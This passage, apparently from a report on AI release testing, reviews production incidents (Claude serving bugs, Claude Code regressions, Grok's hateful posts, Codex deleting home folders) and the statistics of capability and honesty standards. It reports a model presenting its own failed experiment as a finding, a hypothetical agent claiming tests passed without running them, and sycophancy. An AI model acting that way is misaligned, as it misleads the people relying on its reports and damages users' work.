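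The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third bug, in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs, affected an operation that picks out the most probable next tokens. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this fault for almost two weeks.

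In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the postmortem, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation of why its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". For example, if Claude writes a line of code with a stray character, it may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported, so the engineers had few examples to study.

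Averages can hide this kind of fault too. Suppose misrouting lowers the success rate on a task from 90% to 60%. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by only 0.24 percentage points (0.008 × 30). Nobody would notice that drop on a 1,000-question test, where the score typically varies by about one point through chance. If misrouting affects 16% of requests, the overall rate falls by 4.8 points, which is easy to notice.

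Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes and mitigated each one. Anthropic finished rolling out the routing fix on 18 September, more than six weeks after the bug began.

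Anthropic then added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code against a known result. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output. Hearn had a point, because finding the most probable tokens in a list has one correct answer, unlike most questions people ask a chatbot.

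### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults in the programming assistant Claude Code and two related products. The API worked normally throughout.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company considered this worthwhile and explained the change in an in-product message. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most of them left the setting at its default even after Anthropic made it easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

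The effort setting can change a model's behaviour a lot. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared settings on 110 programming tasks, keeping the weights and surrounding software the same. GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.8 took 31.3 at low effort and 54.4 at the highest. A model that inspects fewer files will sometimes miss one it needs, although more actions do not always lead to better code.

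The second fault made Claude Code repeatedly delete the model's earlier reasoning. The program normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each change. It also caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, but the cache expires when the user is away for a while. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later step of the session. The model kept working but increasingly had no record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped the cache from working properly, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

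This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

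The third fault came from two sentences in the system prompt. On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much, and instructed it to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in its final response unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

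A drop of 3% is small enough to miss. Suppose that it means a fall from 80% of tasks to 77%, and that each version attempts 500 different tasks. The typical difference due to chance is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 500) ≈ 0.026

That is 2.6 percentage points, so a real drop of three points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Anthropic would need about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. It could use fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

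Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted towards editing straight away instead of researching the problem first. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match the three causes well.

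Some users felt that Anthropic's first response implied nothing was wrong. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes "in full", but two complaints reported by InfoQ leave some doubt about this. Users said that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which the postmortem does not discuss. One user also said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

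Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could make the model less capable. In 2025 the company had also promised more sensitive evaluations, though that year's faults were in its servers rather than in a product.

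### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that prepares requests for the X version of Grok and accidentally restored a set of old instructions.

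xAI noticed the offensive replies the next morning. To find the cause, it experimented with removing parts of the instructions, and Willison (2025) quotes the lines it identified. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should be engaging like a human. Matching the tone of a post about gardening does no harm, but matching the tone of a hateful post produces more hate.

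The accidental update may have been only one of several causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This deliberate change came before the update. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave another reason, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

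The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and said it would publish the new system prompt. It is unclear what tests, if any, the update had passed. A tester who gave the bot a few dozen provocative posts to answer would probably have seen the problem within an hour.

### Codex, and incidents since June 2026

Sometimes a developer investigates and finds no main cause. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had got worse, although OpenAI saw no sign of this in its own use or its main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. Results also got worse when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. In fewer than 0.25%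 of sessions, a bug in the software that selects tokens had made the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same set-up as its customers and removed more than 60 of the switches it used to turn changes on and off.

OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch (2026) traced a regression to a security measure that ran whenever Codex started. The regression first reached users on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. johnzfitch reported the cause, with benchmarks, on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day, 100 days after the first affected release.

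In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox, which would have limited the damage by restricting what the program could reach (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

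*Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 August that large technology companies had withdrawn AI features within days of launch. On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) warned API customers of a possible fault affecting 6.1 Sol. The first notice gave no cause, so customers could not yet tell whether to expect slow answers, failed requests or wrong answers.

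### How the checks failed

The table sorts the eight main faults by what went wrong with the checks and by where the fault was.

| Fault | Time live | What went wrong with the checks | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | About 5 days | No test for it; testers' warning overruled | Mostly the weights |
| Claude: wrong servers | Over 6 weeks | Tests too weak | Routing |
| Claude: stray characters | 8 days | No specific test for it | Server settings |
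| Claude: compiler bug | Almost 2 weeks | Tests too weak | Compiler |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 34 days | Tests showed a small drop, which Anthropic accepted | Default setting |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 15 days | Tests missed long-idle sessions | Product code |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 days | Tests too weak | System prompt |
| Grok: offensive posts | 16 hours | Unclear | Instructions |

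These causes need different remedies. If nobody has tested a property, the developer can write a test for it, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. If a test is too weak, the developer needs more questions, harder questions or results broken down by server. Neither remedy would necessarily have changed the decision to release the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI already had a warning and chose to trust the other results. To change that decision, OpenAI needed a rule about who could stop the release and on what grounds.

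The lower effort setting is harder to classify. Anthropic's tests correctly showed a small loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind. A programmer who waits for each answer may well prefer a faster model, while one who leaves Claude Code working over lunch would prefer a better one.

Six of the eight faults are Anthropic's, but this doesn't mean its models fail more often than other developers' models. Anthropic published two detailed postmortems, and a developer that publishes nothing would not appear in the table. Google gave no cause for the refusals in the app for trauma survivors.

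The record also over-represents faults that many users could notice. Programmers can see when their code stops working, and they talk to one another online. If a model became slightly worse at explaining benefit rules in Welsh, the people who got wrong answers might never find out, and no company would write a postmortem.

### Certifying the weights or the served system

Seven of the eight faults in the table were outside the weights. A certificate for Sonnet 4's weights would have remained true on 31 August 2025, although 16% of requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour. Even the GPT-4o fault depended partly on the system prompt, since OpenAI reduced the sycophancy by editing the prompt before it replaced the model.

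Testing the weights is still useful, because a fault in them can reach every product that uses the model. But any test of the weights also needs software and settings, which affect the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games tripled when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and let it summarise long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these two settings. The Claude Code bug had the opposite effect on the model's earlier reasoning, which it discarded. A certificate of capability therefore has to state the settings, even if it is meant to be about the weights.

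A certificate for the served system would cover what people use, but it could go out of date within days. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined five projects that develop harnesses, the software that gives a programming model its instructions, tools and memory. The projects averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. If full testing took two days, a project with 18 releases a week could never finish testing one version before the next came out.

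The researchers also ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 programming tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, but later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and actions. Each task was worth two percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. It is still good evidence that the software around a model can get worse without anyone noticing, because the project's automated checks had missed every specific decline the researchers documented. Declines were most often associated with changes to the code that communicates with the model and manages its context, the same area as the Claude Code caching bug.

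Users usually blame the model when this happens, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues. In spring 2026, Claude Code subscribers got worse results from Opus 4.6, while companies that called the same weights through Anthropic's API got normal service. A certificate for "Opus 4.6" would have misled the subscribers, even though it was accurate for the API customers. InfoQ quoted a commenter who objected to Anthropic changing the system prompt after publishing benchmark results that used an older one. The commenter wanted Anthropic to at least tell users about such changes.

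It is most reasonable for a certificate to name the system that the developer tested. For an API model, this means the weights, the serving software and the settings. For a product such as Claude Code, it also includes the system prompt, the defaults and the code that manages the conversation. A company that builds its own product on the API would have to test that product itself, since Anthropic cannot know what prompt the company will write. The developer should repeat the relevant tests after changing any of these parts, as with a release candidate.

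### What a stricter gate would have caught

A stricter gate could probably have stopped three of the eight faults. OpenAI could have blocked the GPT-4o update by testing for sycophancy and setting a limit on the result. Anthropic's broader evaluation detected the effect of the length instruction, so running it before release would have spared users four days of worse code. xAI could have tested Grok's complete set of instructions, including any that older code added, on a sample of real posts.

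The stray characters are a borderline case. Checking answers to English questions for Thai letters is easy, but the fault came from a setting on particular servers. A test of the model before launch would have found nothing, so the check has to run whenever Anthropic changes the servers' settings. The compiler bug is similar. In principle, somebody could have written a test for sessions that had been idle for an hour, but developers cannot anticipate every such combination, and the caching change had already passed an unusually long list of checks.

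These stricter gates would make releases slower and more expensive. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that expense is why harness developers don't run full benchmarks on every change. Users may also have to wait longer for a fix. A developer could limit the expense and delay by running the broad tests only on changes that could affect answers, such as a new system prompt, and using just the ordinary tests for changes such as a new colour scheme.

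For the lower effort setting, a gradual rollout would probably have worked better than a pass/fail test before release. The model might still have met any reasonable minimum standard, and the disagreement was about whether speed was worth a small loss of quality. If Anthropic had given the new default to 5% of users for two weeks, it could have compared their complaints and results with everyone else's.

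Catching the routing bug required continuous monitoring. The bug affected few requests for more than three weeks and became serious when Anthropic made another change, so even a careful staged rollout of the original change might not have revealed it. Comparing answer quality across servers would have been more effective than watching the average, because the misrouted requests all went to the same group of servers.

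A gradual rollout did not stop the GPT-4o update, because the small group of early users liked it. Gradual rollouts are also a poor safeguard against permanent harm. OpenAI can withdraw a version of Codex that deletes people's files, but its first users may already have lost their files.

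## A minimum standard for capability

A test can stop a release only if somebody has decided which results count as failures. A developer could set three kinds of standard for capability, meaning how well a model does a task.

An absolute standard sets a minimum score on a named task, such as solving at least 75% of a set of programming problems. A relative standard limits how much worse a new version can be than the one it replaces, for example by letting the score on each task fall by up to two percentage points. A consistency standard requires the model to do well when it repeats a task, for example by answering at least 75% of the questions correctly in all five attempts.

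If a developer uses only an absolute standard, it can replace a model that scores 95% with one that scores 80%, as long as both meet the minimum score. A relative standard, which compares each model with its predecessor, would prevent this, but it can't be applied to a company's first model, and it lets small losses add up. If each release can lose two points, scores can fall from 92% to 82% in five releases. The developer can avoid this by also setting a minimum score, or by comparing every new version with the same early one.

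Two models can be equally accurate without being equally consistent. Suppose Model A always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong, while Model B has a 90% chance of getting each question right. Over five attempts, Model A is right every time on 90% of the questions, and Model B on only 59% (0.9⁵). Model B isn't necessarily worse, because its users could ask each question five times and take the most common answer, which would be right at least 99% of the time. But that costs five times as much, and it doesn't work for tasks like writing a letter, where no two answers are the same. Model A's users can't fix its errors by asking again, but they can learn which questions to avoid.

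### A model that gets better at coding and worse at law

Suppose a developer has a new version that is better at coding but worse at summarising contracts. Lawyers accept a summary if it gets the parties, dates, obligations and termination terms right and adds nothing that isn't in the contract. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Old version | New version | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
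| Coding problems solved | 80% | 88% | At least 75%; fall of at most 2 points | Pass |
| Contract summaries accepted | 92% | 86% | At least 85% | Pass |
| Change in summaries accepted | – | −6 points | Fall of at most 2 points | Fail |
| Contracts with all five summaries accepted | 84% | 62% | At least 75% | Fail |

The average of the coding and summary scores rises from 86% to 87%, so the developer could truthfully announce an improvement. The new version also meets both floors. A law firm would still be worse off, since 14% of its summaries would now be unacceptable, up from 8%.

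If these failures block the release, programmers have to wait for a better model because of a problem that doesn't affect them. The developer could instead release the new version under a new name, certify it for coding only, and keep the old version available for the law firm. So failing the relative standard is a good reason not to redirect the old name to the new model, but it isn't always a reason to withhold the new model. Failing an absolute floor is more serious, because the model isn't good enough for that task regardless of what other models are available.

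Real models are also better at some tasks than others. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A software company that switched from Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra because of its higher overall score might therefore get worse code.

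*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on its benchmark but which it calls bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, for an average of about 19 per domain. One more failed task therefore lowers a domain's score by about five points, so a developer couldn't use these scores to enforce a two-point limit.

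### A quality gate with published thresholds

The study of automated self-testing by Maiorano is unusual in publishing its thresholds. It covers a marketing assistant that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was still in internal use. Every time a developer merged a change into the main code, a program put a bank of questions to the new build and measured five things:

| Measure | Needed to pass | Range over 38 runs |
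|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers with a source, where the task needs one | At least 80% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes a build only if it passes on all five measures. It rejects a build outright if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, which for sources means below 56%. Anything in between goes to the engineers for a decision. (The pseudocode in the paper applies the 70% rule to response time as well, which would reject a build for being fast. The real gate evidently didn't do this, since it promoted the fastest build.)

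Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 builds and rejected two. Both rejected builds completed 100% of their tasks but gave a source in only half of the cases that needed one. A gate that checked only task completion and speed would have promoted them. This is good evidence for setting a separate minimum for each property, because in an average, the perfect task scores would have offset the missing sources.

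The study is weaker evidence that the thresholds are right. The gate rejected only the first two runs, which had identical source scores, so both rejections may reflect a single fault. The gate also never sent a build to the engineers. Before the study, the assistant had completed about 92–95% of its tasks, and Maiorano set the floor well below that to avoid false alarms. A build that fell from 98% to 81% would still have passed, so the gate would have benefited from a relative standard as well.

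Maiorano also asked two people to judge 60 of the assistant's responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with the gate 67% and 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.17 for one person and zero for the other. This was partly because 16 of the 20 responses the gate had failed were too slow, which nobody could tell from the text. But a language model acting as a further judge rejected nine of the 40 responses that the gate's automatic checks had passed, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off.

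The source check can also pass a bad answer because it looks only at whether a source is present. For legal work, Maiorano suggests checking that the source supports the claim, and for healthcare, raising the safety threshold to at least 99%.

Other researchers have concentrated on finding faults. Maiorano describes two methods. STELLAR is a program that searches for inputs that make an application fail. The other method uses a committee of language models that vote on whether a new version has regressed. The committee scored 0.91 on F1, which combines missed faults and false alarms into one number, compared with 0.78 for a single model. A developer could use either method to find test questions, but would still have to decide how many failures to allow.

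### Gates without published thresholds

*CRAFT* (Kolekar, Sisman et al., 2026) describes how Amazon planned to decide whether to release an assistant that writes code to answer questions about advertising campaigns. Code that fails to run and wrong final answers block the release. Weaker signs of trouble, such as the assistant forgetting a condition the user set earlier, lead to further review. This division is sensible, but one wrong answer in 10,000 presumably wouldn't block a release, and the paper doesn't give the rate that would.

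The paper also shows why a developer should measure consistency separately from the overall score. The researchers trained the assistant in two stages and compared it with a baseline that received the full database documentation in every prompt. After the first stage, the assistant's overall score was 2.6 points above the baseline, but its consistency over repeated runs was 1.4 points below. After the second, its overall score was 9.6 points above the baseline and its consistency 4.1 points above. A developer who checked only the overall score could have released the assistant after the first stage, when it was better on average than the baseline but less consistent. Amazon keeps the absolute scores confidential, so advertisers can't tell from these results how often the assistant is wrong.

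Companies that build products on other developers' models also run their own checks before adopting a model. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, tests candidate models on the features it would use them for, such as code suggestions and fixes for security holes. It also compares their speed and cost with those of the models it already uses. For urgent open-source models, it has a five-day process: two days for a basic quality check, two for fuller tests, and one for a decision. GitLab's handbook sets no minimum score for quality. It calls turnaround time the main measure of how well validation works, but a careless test could also meet its turnaround target.

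UiPath sells software that automates office work. According to UiPath's *LLM model lifecycle*, a model that its developer calls generally available can remain a preview on UiPath's platform, which customers should not use in production, until UiPath finishes its own checks. UiPath promotes the model only after testing its accuracy, speed and reliability in tasks with several steps, and comparing it directly with the model it would replace.

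UiPath's label is closer to a certificate than the developer's label is, because a model has to go through named checks to get it. But UiPath doesn't publish the scores or the size of loss it would accept, so customers can't tell how demanding the checks are. The checks also suggest that UiPath doesn't consider the developer's GA label enough for its customers. If the developer's label certified more, UiPath could skip some of the general tests, though it would still have to test its own workflows.

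### How many tests a floor needs

Suppose a developer wants to certify that a model gets a routine task wrong less than 1% of the time. It runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer that runs 100 trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 trials without a failure, or about 475 if it decides in advance to allow one failure.

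Requiring 300 trials without a failure protects customers but often blocks models that meet the standard. A model that fails 0.5% of the time fails half as often as the standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing (0.995³⁰⁰). Even a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would be blocked about a quarter of the time. A developer that wants such models to pass reliably has to run more trials and allow a few failures.

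Chance affects scores measured against other floors too. In the contract example, the new version scored 86% against a floor of 85%. If that score came from 300 contracts, the standard error would be about two points and the 95% lower bound about 83%, so the developer couldn't be confident that the model met the floor. A certificate should therefore require the lower bound, rather than the score, to meet the floor.

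### How many tests a comparison needs

Showing that a new version is not materially worse takes far more tests. Suppose that both versions are right 90% of the time and the developer wants to rule out a fall of two points or more. If each version answers its own random sample of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

SE = √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n) = √(0.18 / n)

The new version passes if the observed fall plus 1.645 × SE is less than two points. The factor of 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a version that is really two points worse to 5%. But an equally good version will sometimes do worse by bad luck, and the developer wants it to pass at least 80% of the time. In 80% of tests, its observed fall will be less than 0.842 × SE. Both conditions hold if:

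(1.645 + 0.842) × SE = 0.02

n = 0.18 × 2.487² / 0.02² ≈ 2,800

The developer therefore needs about 2,800 questions for each version. It would need four times as many to rule out a fall of one point. The two-point standard permits a version that really is one point worse, but such a version would pass the test with 2,800 questions only about a third of the time.

The developer can save questions by giving both versions the same ones. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate samples one version may get more of the hard ones by chance. With shared questions this can't happen, and a question that both versions get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between their scores. If d is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, the number needed is:

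n = d × 2.487² / 0.02²

If the versions' errors were unrelated, d would be 0.18 and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed. In the earlier example of negative flips, of 1,000 questions, each version got 60 right that the other got wrong, so d was 0.12 and the developer would need about 1,900 questions. If d were 0.06, the developer would need about 930.

Checking several uses further increases the number of questions needed. Suppose the developer runs the 2,800-question test separately for coding, contracts and three other uses. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one has an 80% chance of passing each test, but only a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). Raising that to 80% would take about 5,100 questions per use for each version. A developer therefore has reason to choose a short list of uses, though leaving them untested isn't a good alternative.

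Whether it is practical to run this many tests depends mostly on how long grading takes. In Maiorano's study, each extra test added about six seconds, so 2,800 would take less than five hours. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check a contract summary, grading 2,800 summaries from each version would take more than 900 hours.

### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

Running a few tasks many times takes less work than writing new ones, but it measures something different. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on ten tasks from companies' private code. Each combination attempted each task eight times, for a total of 640 scored runs. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%).

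Eight attempts give a fair idea of how consistent the model is on each task. They say much less about how it would do on an eleventh. Suppose that the results of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating performance on new tasks, the 80 attempts are then worth about as much as single attempts at 18 different tasks:

80 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 18

The rule of three has the same limitation. If a developer asks one question 300 times and gets 300 good answers, it has good evidence about that question and hardly any about other questions. To test minimum capability and consistency together, the developer could ask 300 different questions five times each and report the average score and the share of questions that the model got right every time.

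### Whether benchmarks measure real work

Even with enough questions, a test may have little to do with the job a customer wants done. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index (Hong, November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Epoch had run a similar comparison in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design and research planning. It had about the same information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt at each task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

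A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A grader could give it credit for running the experiment and writing up the results, even though its conclusion was wrong.

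The result also depends on how high the standard is. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could use it without edits. In late 2025, models reached 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. A developer could therefore make the same model look ready or unready by changing the minimum standard, so the certificate has to state that standard and describe what work at that level looks like.

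The best reply to the objection is that a floor doesn't have to cover all work. A developer can certify only the uses it has tested and declared, such as summarising English tenancy agreements of up to 40 pages. Epoch's results support this approach because they show that a model can be good enough for one task but not for others. Its researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. On the remaining tasks, the same model met only 65% of the criteria on average.

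A developer might respond by declaring only easy uses. The list would still be informative, because a hospital whose use wasn't on it would know it had to do its own testing. But a bare "stable" label would hide how short the list was. Declaring uses also can't protect people from failures in uses the developer never considered, and an app that takes statements from trauma survivors might well have been such a use.

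Realistic tests are expensive, so they are usually small. Even if a model had completed all 11 of Epoch's tasks perfectly, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. A developer could use a small set of expert-graded tasks to check that a larger, automatically graded test produces similar results, then use the larger test to measure the model's performance. Maiorano's comparison with human judges is one such check, and it revealed faults that the automatic test had missed.

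### Keeping the test fair

A model that saw the questions in training can reach a minimum score from memory. Specific Labs uses private code partly for this reason. Kolekar and colleagues searched their training data for sequences of 13 tokens that also appeared in a mathematics test, then inspected the matches by hand. This finds copied questions but can miss reworded ones. Epoch tested models on a strategy game that had been out for nearly a decade, and as a check also had them play the sequel, released in 2026. The top models did reasonably well on the sequel too, so their results on the original probably didn't come only from prior knowledge.

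Tests also go out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists several well-known benchmarks as legacy, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. A test that nearly all the best models pass can still serve as a minimum standard if its questions haven't leaked. An index is less convenient for this purpose because a model's score can change. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, while Mantell and Stewart report 169.

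Developers can replace leaked questions, but the new ones may be harder or easier. In Maiorano's study, task success tended to fall as the question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions, probably because the added questions were harder. Developers who change the questions therefore have to run the old model on the new set before comparing it with the new model. They also need to check the questions. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to assess the other four.

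A developer can also get a misleading pass by testing many candidates and reporting only the best result. Suppose it runs 300 trials on each of ten candidates that all fail exactly 1% of the time. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. To prevent this, the developer can publish the threshold before testing, disclose how many candidates it tried, and retest the chosen one on questions that none of them has seen.

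## A minimum standard for honesty

A capability test measures how often a model gets a task right, but not how it behaves when it fails. Even if two models fail equally often, a hospital could work with one that answers "I don't know" long before it could trust one that makes something up.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

An answer is honest if it reflects the model's own evidence or belief, even if it is inaccurate. Suppose a museum's chatbot tells everyone who asks that the building opened in 1904, when it opened in 1907. The chatbot is being honest, though it has the date wrong. If the museum told it to say "1907" to visitors, and it did so while still treating 1904 as the true date everywhere else, its answer would be dishonest despite being accurate.

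A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a user asks which of two buses is faster, and the model answers, "Probably the 12, but I'm only 60% sure." If the 12 turns out to be slower, the answer was inaccurate, but it isn't evidence of poor calibration, since about four in ten answers given with 60% confidence should be wrong.

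Abstention means declining to answer, usually by saying that one doesn't know. It is often honest, but it can also hide something. For example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a heater is under a safety recall, and the chatbot replies, "I don't have any information about that," although the shop gave it the recall notice.

Sycophancy can look like a reasonable change of mind. A pupil asks for 17 × 24, and the model correctly answers 408. The pupil writes, "I'm pretty sure it's 418," and the model apologises and agrees. If the model had answered 418 and the pupil had corrected it to 408, agreeing would have been right. A sycophancy test therefore has to count changes from right answers to wrong ones, rather than all changes.

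Deception means trying to make someone believe something false. It overlaps with sycophancy when a model tells the owner of a business plan that it is brilliant but would tell anyone else that it is poor. But a sales chatbot deceives without pleasing anyone when it says "Your boiler could fail any day" after its own diagnosis found no fault.

An agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as editing files and running programs, can also mislead people about its own work. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug and run the tests. The agent replies, "Fixed, and all 40 tests pass," but it never ran them. The tests might pass, but the agent had no evidence for saying so. If it had run the tests and misread the results, it would have made an honest mistake. A reviewer can check the command log to see whether the agent ran the tests.

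### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score with a one-point penalty per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 45 |

Model A is more accurate. If each wrong answer costs λ points and declining costs nothing, the scores are:

A = 60 − 40λ

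B = 55 − 10λ

The two are equal when 5 = 30λ, so B comes out ahead once the penalty exceeds one sixth of a point.

The reason such a small penalty is enough is easier to see if we treat A as a version of B that guesses instead of declining. A guessed on the 35 questions that B declined, and got five right and 30 wrong. A's accuracy score includes the five right answers but no penalty for the 30 wrong ones. Anyone who thinks six wrong answers do more harm than one right answer does good should prefer B.

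*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring helps explain why models present false statements as fact. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Even if the text contained no errors, the model would make some, because many facts follow no pattern it could learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

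Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But developers compete on benchmarks that mostly give no credit for saying so. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave none. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer that contained a false statement. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess can only raise the score, so a model tuned to these tests will learn to guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

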